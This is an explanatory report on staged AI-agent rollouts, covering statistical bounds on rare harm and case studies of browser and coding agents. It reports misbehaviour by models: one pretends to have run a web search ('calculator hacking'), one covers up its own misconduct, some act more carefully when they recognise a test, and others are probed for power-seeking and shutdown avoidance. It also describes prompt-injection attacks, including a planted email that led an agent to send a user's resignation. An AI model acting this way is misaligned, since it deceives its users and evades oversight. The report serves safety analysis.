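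The kind of test matters a great deal in a small stage. An inferiority test stops the release if there is evidence that the new version is worse. A non-inferiority test lets the release continue only if there is evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a chosen margin. With 50 users, there is rarely enough evidence for either conclusion, so most new versions would pass an inferiority test and fail a non-inferiority test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) explains that Spotify requires non-inferiority for its guardrails but uses inferiority tests for some company-wide metrics, because staff then don't have to choose a margin. This is a reasonable compromise for a music app, but an inferiority test would approve almost any agent in its first week with permission to send email.

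Even the stronger test depends on choosing the right metrics. Under the decision rule in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, a rollout with no guardrail metrics passes automatically. A company that watches many metrics also has to decide how many must look good. LinkedIn's method expands a release if no metric looks clearly bad and at least 80% look safe. That helps avoid needless delays when staff are watching more than 100 business metrics, but the metric for unauthorised payments should not be among the 20% still in doubt. A metric can also improve for bad reasons, which is why LinkedIn's risk formula counts large changes in either direction.

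### Where agents break the assumptions

Li and colleagues, like Manski, assume that the version one person uses does not affect anyone else's results. An agent that can alter shared data breaks this assumption, so keeping a stage small may not limit the harm, and the measured harm may be wrong. If agents on the new version fill a shared calendar with mistaken bookings, the control group is harmed too, and the difference between the groups understates the damage.

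The comparison can even favour the worse version. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) studies algorithms that learn from each other's data during a test, and proposes checking whether results across all users improve as more people get the new version, as they should if it really is better. If results get worse, the developer should investigate. The check takes little effort, but it works only after the developer has expanded the release at least once, so it cannot protect the people in the first stage.

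The algorithm also works only if harm shows up before the next stage begins. Netflix's devices report a failed video within seconds, but someone may not notice for a month that an agent deleted the wrong folder. If each stage lasts a week, the developer will by then have sized the next three or four stages as if the first had gone well. Longer stages would help, as would reserving part of the budget for harm nobody has reported yet.

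Agents can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks what data an agent has seen, which tools it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Every agent in its experiments eventually committed a safety violation when left unsupervised, and some kinds of task had a sharp point of no return. A developer should therefore count harm per completed task rather than per action. Results from a stage of short tasks are also poor evidence of how much harm agents will do on long ones.

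Another assumption is that only averages matter. The budget is a net figure, so gains for some people offset losses for others. Saving 1,000 people six minutes each cancels out one person losing 100 hours of work. The appendix by Li and colleagues lets the developer define the cost differently, for example as the worst result among several metrics. A developer could also count only losses. Either choice works better for agents, but neither helps with a catastrophe so rare that no early stage is likely to contain one.

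Finally, conditions may change during the comparison. Attackers learn about a new agent, and its users begin to trust it with more. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary testing has had little formal study under changing conditions.

### Limiting behaviour as well as numbers

Several methods from 2026 limit how differently a new system may behave, which is useful when even one user's agent could do serious damage. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts with an existing system whose average risk is acceptable, then uses test data to find how far the new system's choices can depart from the old one's before the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable level. A developer updating a working agent has a safe system to start from, but there may be none for an agent with an entirely new ability.

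*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) also keeps a safe system to fall back on, but controls the chance that the risk exceeds the limit in any given round. This is stricter than controlling the average, which can stay within the limit when many safe rounds offset a few dangerous ones. But the guarantee applies to each round separately. If the rounds were independent, a 5% chance in each would mean about a 40% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in ten. Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting one tolerance across the whole release.

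A similar build-up can happen across updates. If each new version is allowed to be 1% worse than the last on some ability, ten updates can make that ability about 10% worse without any version failing a test. Lonkar therefore compares each new version with a fixed reference version, instead of the most recent one, and requires it to pass on every important ability. Permissions and human approvals are separate conditions that a high score cannot override. Lonkar has tested the statistics only in a simplified simulation, not yet on a working agent.

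## What can a small trial show about rare, severe harm?

Suppose 1,000 people each give a new agent 20 tasks, and nothing goes wrong. The developer can now be almost certain that the agent fails less than once in every 1,000 tasks, because a failure that common would have shown up. But 20,000 harmless tasks are very little evidence about a failure that happens once in a million tasks.

### The rule of three

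Let *p* be the chance that a task causes harm, and assume that it is the same for every task and that the tasks are independent. The chance that *n* tasks in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean trial. For 95% confidence, that is the rate at which a clean trial would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

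(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers have discussed since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For the 20,000 tasks, the upper bound is 1.5 harmful tasks in every 10,000. If the agent later carries out ten million tasks a day, 1,500 of them would be harmful at that rate. A one-in-a-million failure has about a 2% chance of appearing in the trial, but at full scale it would happen about ten times a day.

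The bound is an upper limit, and a best guess would be lower. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, puts the chance of harm on the next task at 1/(*n* + 2), or about one in 20,000. At that rate, about 500 tasks a day would be harmful. Neither rule justifies an estimate of zero after a trial with no observed harm, and Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

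Very small trials can still be useful when the harm is common. In Carter and Woolson's example, up to 31% of patients who take the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

Detecting rarer harms takes far more people. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the researchers could rule out only rates above 2.4 per 1,000. They also expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. The developer of an AI agent has the same difficulty with deleted files, because people also delete the wrong files when they work without an agent.

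The developer would need 30 million tasks without a harmful one to bring the upper bound down to one harmful task a day at full scale. A thousand users doing 20 tasks a day would take more than four years to complete that many. A full release would complete them in three days, but it would expose everyone to the risk the trial was meant to measure. Proving a driverless car safe by driving it is slow for the same reason.

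The developer can also use the bound as the worst case in Manski's formula for the share of users who should get a new version. Suppose the agent saves 0.1 hours per task, but a harmful task destroys 10,000 hours of a company's work. If the agent never causes harm, the average gain is 0.1 hours per task. If it causes harm at the upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000 tasks, the average loss is 1.4 hours. With the old version counted as zero, the formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 1.4), so a fifteenth of users should get the agent. After ten times as many clean tasks, the share would rise to two thirds. These shares are slightly too high, because the true rate could still be above a 95% bound.

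### Forecasting from near misses

A trial can yield more information if the developer measures how close each task came to going wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for queries, the requests that people send to a model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. The paper calls the chance of the dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test would treat two queries alike if both got refusals, even if one had an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other had one of one in a billion.

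Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast three things about a release that will handle *n* queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*.

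The total risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, just as a one-in-a-million chance of harm per user adds up across a million users.

All three forecasts depend on queries that are riskier than any in the test. To estimate them, the researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume that theirs follows the type called a Gumbel distribution, and proceed as follows:

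1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, work out what share of the test queries scored at least that high.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line. The upper end of a Gumbel distribution is almost straight when plotted this way.
4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/*n*, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast worst-query risk for *n* queries.

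Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst-query risk is 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, the forecast risk keeps growing because the size of the exponent falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000.

| Number of queries | Worst-query risk | Basis |
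|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no harmful answers at all.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each one, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models answering the queries were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from its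 word probabilities.

The paper compared its method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 50 and the simpler method's by a factor of about 250 (average errors of 1.7 and 2.4 powers of ten). The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%. This may be the more important comparison for a safety decision, because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

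The forecasts may still be useful despite an average error of a factor of 50, because the errors varied widely. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more than a factor of 50. Many of the probabilities were also tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

The size of the test made a large difference. These are the average errors, again in powers of ten, for forecasts of the worst-query risk among 10,000 queries:

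| Queries in the test | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |

The new method had no advantage with 100 queries. In a test that small, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which is probably too far from the extreme to show its shape. With 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores are the top hundredth.

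The method did better at forecasting behaviour frequency, with average errors of about 0.8, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. The researchers also tried it on misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions that gave the model a chance to seek power or avoid being shut down. They varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and forecast which answers the most troublesome prompt would produce. The average error was five percentage points, against 12 for the bell curve. When no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the bell curve, so the method's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

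The simulated releases were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to real services, which handle billions of queries a day, but checking that would have required millions to billions of test queries. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones may refuse more consistently, which would make the probabilities smaller and harder to measure.

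### Measuring smaller probabilities

Later work has reduced the number of answers needed to measure rare harm. Estimating a one-in-10,000 chance by asking the same question repeatedly takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sample harmful answers from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by adjusting its internal activity. They then correct for the change. If the original model is 200 times less likely than the unsafe one to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 of a harmful answer. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a one-in-10,000 chance from 500 answers.

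The same researchers also showed that trying each request only once can miss many harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, using its most likely wording. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

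An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 tries per request it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. The real gap between one try and 10,000 may therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk among new queries, using 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but they covered only a little more than twice as many requests as they were based on. The result therefore supports the measurements more than it supports long extrapolations like those of Jones and colleagues.

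### Right once and right every time

Ordinary mistakes vary from one try to the next as well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers.

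Most of these mistakes would do little harm. The scores also do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Scores are rising, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best consistent score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

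A small trial can miss an agent's unreliability because early users may try each feature once, while later users rely on it every day. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 54% of the time. A developer can test for this in a small trial, without exposing more people, by having the agent repeat the same tasks in slightly different forms.

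### Replaying old conversations

Developers with an existing product can also run a large trial without new users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

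Across three of those releases, the forecast rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most wants to know about before a release.

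The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

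Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems would risk the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and gave it access to copies of the original code and records of past responses. Another model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

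Even a replay of this size is likely to miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the skewed sample. This would not help if a new ability created a danger that no old conversation could trigger.

### People who are missing from the trial

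All of these methods assume that later use will resemble the trial. Suppose accountants do 1% of the tasks in a trial of 20,000, and the agent harms only accountants, once in every 1,000 of their tasks. With only 200 accounting tasks, the trial has an 82% chance of showing no harm. If accountants later do 30% of ten million daily tasks, there will be 3,000 harmful tasks a day, twice the upper bound that the rule of three gives after a harmless trial. The developer can apply the rule to each group separately, as drug researchers do for age groups. For accountants, 200 harmless tasks give an upper bound of 1.5 in 100, so the developer would at least see how little the trial had tested their work.

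Williams and colleagues found that a mismatch in users does not always make a forecast useless. When they replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. But both sets consisted of conversations between people and a model, so the result is little help in predicting what happens when a chatbot can also send payments.

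Before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic had a small group test it for 24 hours (*System Card*, 2026). The test missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in later, monitored use. This included clear cases of the model covering up its own misconduct, which monitoring found in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the group small makes it harder to test the model in enough different settings. A developer can ease this problem by choosing people for the variety of their work, since 1,000 users from 50 occupations create about as much exposure as 1,000 programmers.

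Attackers are a harder group to include. A pilot with 1,000 invited users may contain none, because there is little to steal and few people know about it. Once millions of people use the agent, attackers have a reason to study it, and they can keep trying until something works. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, while the most effective of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. An attacker who finds such a wording can reuse it and share it, so the average risk in the trial no longer matters much. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt in this way. A developer therefore has to hire people to attack the system during the trial, and treat their results separately from those of ordinary users.

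The model may also behave differently in a trial, because some models can recognise a test and act more carefully than they would in real use.

### Harm that comes late or all at once

A trial may report no harm because nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers checked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If monitoring catches only one harmful task in ten, 20,000 tasks with no detected harm provide only as much evidence as 2,000 would if monitoring caught every harmful task, and the upper bound rises from 1,500 harmful tasks a day to 15,000.

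A short trial may provide no evidence about harm that takes longer to discover. If a mistake in a tax return comes to light only when an inspector writes a year later, a two-week trial ends before the outcome of any return is known, however many the agent files. The developer can get evidence during the trial by having an accountant check a sample of the returns.

The rule of three also assumes that the tasks are independent, but one user's tasks often resemble each other. If a failure depends on how someone has set up their computer, the trial contains 1,000 independent observations, one per user, instead of 20,000. The upper bound is then three in every 1,000 users. At ten million tasks a day and 20 tasks per user, up to 1,500 people could be affected. If all their tasks go wrong, that is 30,000 harmful tasks a day.

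Failures can also affect many users at once, because their agents all run the same model and may depend on the same outside services. Suppose some event, such as a change to a popular website, makes the agent dangerous on one unpredictable day a year. A two-week trial has about a 4% chance of including that day. Adding users does not raise that chance, because the trial still covers only two weeks. For this kind of failure, a trial with 100 users over 20 weeks is a better test than one with 1,000 users over two weeks, even though users complete the same number of tasks in both.

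## How are AI agents given more freedom step by step?

A developer can expand an agent's rollout by admitting more users or by letting the agent do more for existing users. Anthropic did both with Claude in Chrome, its browser agent. The August 2025 pilot had 1,000 users, and by default the agent asked them before taking risky actions. A year later, Anthropic announced that the agent was generally available on every paid plan, with a classifier approving routine actions instead of the user.

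### The 1,000-user pilot

For the pilot described in *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Users decided which websites Claude could visit. Claude asked before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data. Anthropic blocked financial, adult and piracy sites, but only advised users to avoid legal and medical sites.

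Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of prompt injection. The new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title or in invisible form fields, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude rarely asks the user to confirm its actions. In the default mode, a user would have had a chance to stop some of the successful attacks.

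### Was 11.2% too high?

On launch day, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. He struggled to see when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection, and he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to judge the risks.

The 11.2% is the share of attacks that worked, not the share of tasks that went wrong. If 1,000 users each give the agent 20 tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 runs into an attack, there are two attacks a day and one succeeds every four or five days. With a million users and the same rates, about 224 attacks would succeed every day. The true figure would probably be higher, because a large audience attracts more attackers.

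The small number of users limited the total harm but did not reduce the risk to each user. An attacker who knew that somebody used the agent could send that person ten different malicious emails. If each had an independent 11.2% chance of working, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one worked.

Blocking certain sites only partly limited what a successful attack could reach. Claude could not open a bank's website, but it could open the user's email, and anyone who controls an email account can often reset the passwords of other accounts. Many people's browsers are also logged in to systems they share with colleagues, so an attack could affect people who had not volunteered to take part.

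Willison's objection is convincing against a general release at that rate, and Anthropic did not attempt one. It said it first wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero". The objection is weaker against a pilot with 1,000 volunteers, no banking and confirmations switched on. But confirmations protect people only if they read them, and Willison's main doubt was whether they would.

### More users and more powers at once

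Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list the steps up to December 2025. The last row comes from the announcement of general availability.

| Date | New users | New powers or models |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and navigating |
| 16 September | Expansion to 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
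| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs; Sonnet 4.5 as default model |
| 15 October | None | Image uploads; Haiku 4.5 as default model |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; carrying out a whole plan after one approval; choice of Opus 4.5 |
| 18 December | All other paid plans | Repeating a recorded workflow; control from Anthropic's coding agent and desktop app |
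| 26 August 2026 | None (every paid plan already had the beta) | Automatic approval of actions |

Most steps expanded the audience and the permissions at the same time, so a rise in complaints after 24 November could have come from inexperienced users, scheduled tasks or the new model. Exposure also grows faster when both expand together, because there are more agents and each one does more.

Anthropic could instead have followed GovTech's order and given the new powers to experienced users first, while new users started with the old ones. That takes longer, and a company with competitors may not want to wait.

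The final step only widened permissions, which makes it easier to study. Anthropic also released it in stages. According to *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Max and Team subscribers got the new side panel first, Pro subscribers were to follow over several weeks, and companies on the Enterprise plan had to turn the extension on themselves.

Anthropic gave different reasons for different expansions. In November 2025, it cited better resistance to attack. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against the best combination of model and safeguards, and that this is still a "meaningful risk". In December, Anthropic cited months of real-world testing, and in August 2026 it said its improved defences had given it the confidence to proceed. None of these announcements mentions a standard set in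 advance, so outsiders cannot check whether the agent met an existing standard or Anthropic adjusted the standard to fit the agent's results.

The block on financial sites was temporary. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks users for permission before opening them, while adult and piracy sites stay blocked. Anthropic still strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts.

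Other limits apply whatever the user chooses. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails or files, which would rule out deleting an inbox, as happened in Anthropic's early test. But the same list bars Claude from following instructions in emails or web pages, which is what a successful prompt injection makes it do. At least part of the list therefore describes how Claude should behave rather than what it is unable to do. According to the announcement of the new side panel, Claude asks before making purchases, so users may not know whether purchases are barred or only need their approval.

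### Why the test scores do not form a trend

Anthropic's published success rates for prompt injection look like a steady fall from 23.6% to almost nothing, but they come from different tests.

| Published | Attacks | What Anthropic tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version without new safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | Same | Pilot version with new safeguards | 11.2% |
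| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | About 1% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Same | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with current safeguards | 0% |
| August 2026 | Same | Fable 5 with current safeguards | 0.3% |

The two Opus 4.5 rows describe nearly the same product, but the second rate is more than ten times the first. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Anthropic had retired its original test because no attack in it succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the extra safeguards. Replacing it was sensible, since a test that every new model passes can't show which one is safer. But the 11.2% from the pilot and the 0.3% from 2026 come from different tests, so they aren't directly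 comparable.

Anthropic also changed how it ran and scored the tests. The November 2025 models ran without extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning a model does before it acts. It can't be turned off in Fable 5, so the 2026 tests used it for every model. Anthropic also replaced the old grading model, which was no longer available, with one that produces fewer false alarms. The newer rates count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes finishes a task without opening the page that contains the attack.

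The fair comparison is within the 2026 test, where the rate fell from 16.7% for the late-2025 product to between 0% and 0.3% for the current one. Much of that drop came from the model itself, since the rate without added safeguards was 17.6% for Opus 4.5 and 3.8% for Opus 5. The rest came from two kinds of automatic check. Probes screen web content and warn Claude about likely attacks, and the new classifier compares each action with what the user originally asked for.

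The only attacks that still worked were against Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic rated them all low in severity after checking them by hand. The gap between 0.3% and zero may be partly luck, since a test can miss failures that rare. Even so, a new model can easily become the weak point of a mature product. Anthropic uses attacks that succeed against its current models to train later models and safeguards, so its defences are likely to be best at stopping the mistakes that earlier models made. A new model may make different mistakes, so it can be the least-tested component even when it scores better than earlier models.

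### How OpenAI and Microsoft staged their agents

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes Operator, a browser agent released to a small group of users in January 2025. Operator refused banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks, and it asked the user for confirmation in 92% of the test cases that called for it. On sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A separate monitor paused it when the screen seemed to contain a prompt injection.

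Prompt injections succeeded against the model behind OpenAI's Operator in 23% of 31 test scenarios, down from 62% without safeguards. OpenAI had chosen scenarios in which earlier versions failed, so neither figure measures how often the model fails in everyday use. OpenAI's reviewers judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning, and the monitor caught it.

OpenAI also counted mistakes that Operator made without an attacker's involvement. Without safeguards, Operator made 13 troublesome errors in 100 typical tasks. Five were irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation on a similar share of risky actions, so the estimate seems to depend on users noticing the mistake whenever they are asked.

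In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. It went to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers (TechRadar, *ChatGPT Agent shows that there's a whole new world*), a much wider group than Operator's. To compensate, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory, so that attackers could not steal from it, and let the terminal download little more than images and certain datasets. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company may revisit both limits.

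The new agent's model was not safer in every respect. By then, OpenAI had moved Operator to a model based on its o3 system, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Test | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted attacks that told it to fetch private data and send it out | 75% | 67% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 98% | 89% |

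The first two rows show results for the model without OpenAI's monitors and confirmations, which might have stopped some of the failures. But people who moved from Operator to ChatGPT agent got more tools and a model that was worse at protecting private data in one of the tests most relevant to those tools. An average across all three rows would have hidden that worse result.

When OpenAI released its Atlas browser, it restricted what the agent could do much more than who could use it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced the browser for Mac users worldwide in October 2025, including those on the free plan, and an agent mode for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and users could keep it logged out of their accounts. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks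 for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to July's system card for information on prompt injection. The complaint is reasonable because Atlas created new risks by giving the agent access to the user's own browsing history and logged-in sites.

Two later updates changed the agent without changing who had access to it. In December 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. In one, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent, following instructions in a planted email, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company trained a new model against such attacks and sent it to all Atlas users. Rolling out a security fix slowly leaves users who are still waiting open to a known attack, but a retrained model is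 also a new component that may have flaws of its own.

The other update, in February 2026, made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes (2026). The agent gained no new permissions, but one bad instruction could now affect more emails before the agent stopped.

OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent into other products. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes this as a reshuffle, not a retreat from browsing. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads and help with account logins among the successor's improvements. OpenAI says it is building on what it learned from Atlas, but the notice cites no safety result to justify allowing downloads. When a company moves an agent into a new product, it can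 lift a restriction without formally deciding that the evidence supports doing so.

Microsoft limited both the audience and the permissions of its browser agent for Edge. It released the agent as an optional preview in October 2025, and the agent could visit only approved sites unless the user allowed others. According to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), the agent also could not download files or use saved passwords.

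In December 2025, a build of Microsoft's Windows preview for volunteers let agents use connectors, which link them to apps and system tools. The same build tightened a limit by making Windows ask the user by default before an agent opened their personal folders. Microsoft promised more detailed security and privacy controls before general release. This promise is easier to check than a promise to wait for "confidence", although a control can exist without working well.

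### Do people who approve every action really supervise?

All these previews relied on users to stop mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a practice environment. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier behind automatic approval blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also got worse with practice, refusing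 about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. A person who saw only the few commands the classifier flagged as doubtful might pay closer attention, but the experiment did not test that.

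The testers had no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The findings may also apply less well to browsers, because most people can recognise an email to the wrong person more easily than a programmer can spot a destructive command in a long line of code. Still, these differences would have to be enormous to reverse such a large gap.

Frequent requests for approval also lead people to turn off supervision. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A developer who requires approval for every action in an early stage may therefore end up with less supervision than one who rarely requires it.

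People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single actions, although many of those rejections must be about quality, not safety. Claude in Chrome's original side panel showed users a plan before Claude started work. In the newer panel, users who choose manual approval get a request before each action but no plan, so Anthropic has dropped the form of approval that people appear to read. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks. Interrupting works only while somebody is watching, which is unlikely during a scheduled task.

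Automatic approval was also rolled out in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a preview for Claude Code's Team plan, and it became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Browser users got it that month, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. There is also a kind of rollback, in which Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

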